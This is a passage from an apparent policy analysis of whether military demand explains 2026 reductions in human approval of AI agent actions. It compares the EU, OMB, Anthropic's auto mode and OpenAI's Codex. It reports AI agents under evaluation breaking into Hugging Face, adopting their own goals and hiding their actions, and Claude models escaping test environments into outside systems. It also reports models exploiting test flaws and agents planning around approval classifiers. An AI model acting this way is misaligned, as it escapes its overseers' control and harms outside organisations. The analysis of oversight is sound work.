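Some of the pressure in 2026 was for more human control. On 21 September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the General Assembly, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel attributes the incident partly to neglected basic security, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt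 goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it concludes that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can reliably control agents.

That finding weakens the case for automatic approval, because a classifier that catches 89 percent of obviously dangerous commands may do worse against an agent that understands it and plans around it. Bored human reviewers would probably do even worse, so the finding supports limiting what an agent can access more than returning to approval prompts.

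Anthropic imposed such a limit on its own tests. According to Mascellino, the company has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests of unreleased models and found that some models had exploited mistakes in how the test environments were set up, but that none of these mistakes had led to a compromise of outside systems.

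Anthropic's customers, by contrast, approve fewer actions under auto mode. The two policies are compatible because testing a model's most dangerous abilities calls for tighter limits than a programmer's routine work does. Since a company can tighten control in one setting while reducing approval in another, the number of approval prompts is a poor measure of its overall caution.

### What would have happened without military demand

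Applying the test for spillover to these changes gives different answers for rules and practice:

| Change | Human approval | Does the stated case cite defence or speed? | Explanation without military demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay | Requirement kept but postponed | No, it cites missing standards | Sufficient |
| 2025 OMB memo | Weakened | Yes, national security and faster adoption | Probably sufficient, but rivalry with other countries may have contributed |
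| White House accord | No approval rule, but more checks on companies | No, it cites public confidence | Sufficient, given the recent incidents |
| Users' own automatic approval | Reduced | No survey of their reasons, but convenience fits | Sufficient |
| Auto mode as the default | Reduced | Only faster work for customers | Sufficient |

Evidence on this question usually lacks a comparison with a developer that has no military customers. Anthropic's auto mode comes closest to providing one. The Pentagon had ordered its staff in March to remove Anthropic's products, so by August Anthropic had less reason to design for the Pentagon than the other three companies that won awards in 2025, but it still reduced human approval. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had already built Claude Gov and worked with the Pentagon for more than a year, and some of what it learned could have gone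 into auto mode. But many of its civilian users had been turning off the approval prompts, which gave it a strong reason to replace them.

The timing doesn't suggest that the Pentagon's example changed users' habits either. If "Speed Wins" had led programmers to supervise less, the longest Claude Code turns might have grown faster after the strategy came out on 9 January, but they became somewhat shorter from the middle of the month. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic thinks the arrival of many new users and the end of the holidays explain the drop, and few programmers are likely to have read the strategy.

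The influence of military demand is harder to judge for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Its "Auto-review" mode also replaces some human approval with an automatic check, and OpenAI was working closely with the Pentagon during 2026. OpenAI has the same commercial reasons as Anthropic to offer such a mode, so it would very likely exist without military customers. OpenAI's internal plans aren't public, so it isn't clear whether those customers' requests brought the mode forward by a few months.

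Civilian evidence may now influence the military. An officer who wants to remove approval steps could cite Anthropic's experiment, in which people missed most of the dangerous commands and got worse as the prompts continued. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run individual commands. Users may have rejected many of the plans as a matter of taste, but they were at least reading them. This finding would support asking a commander to approve a whole plan, which is close to what NSCAI recommended for weapons in 2021.
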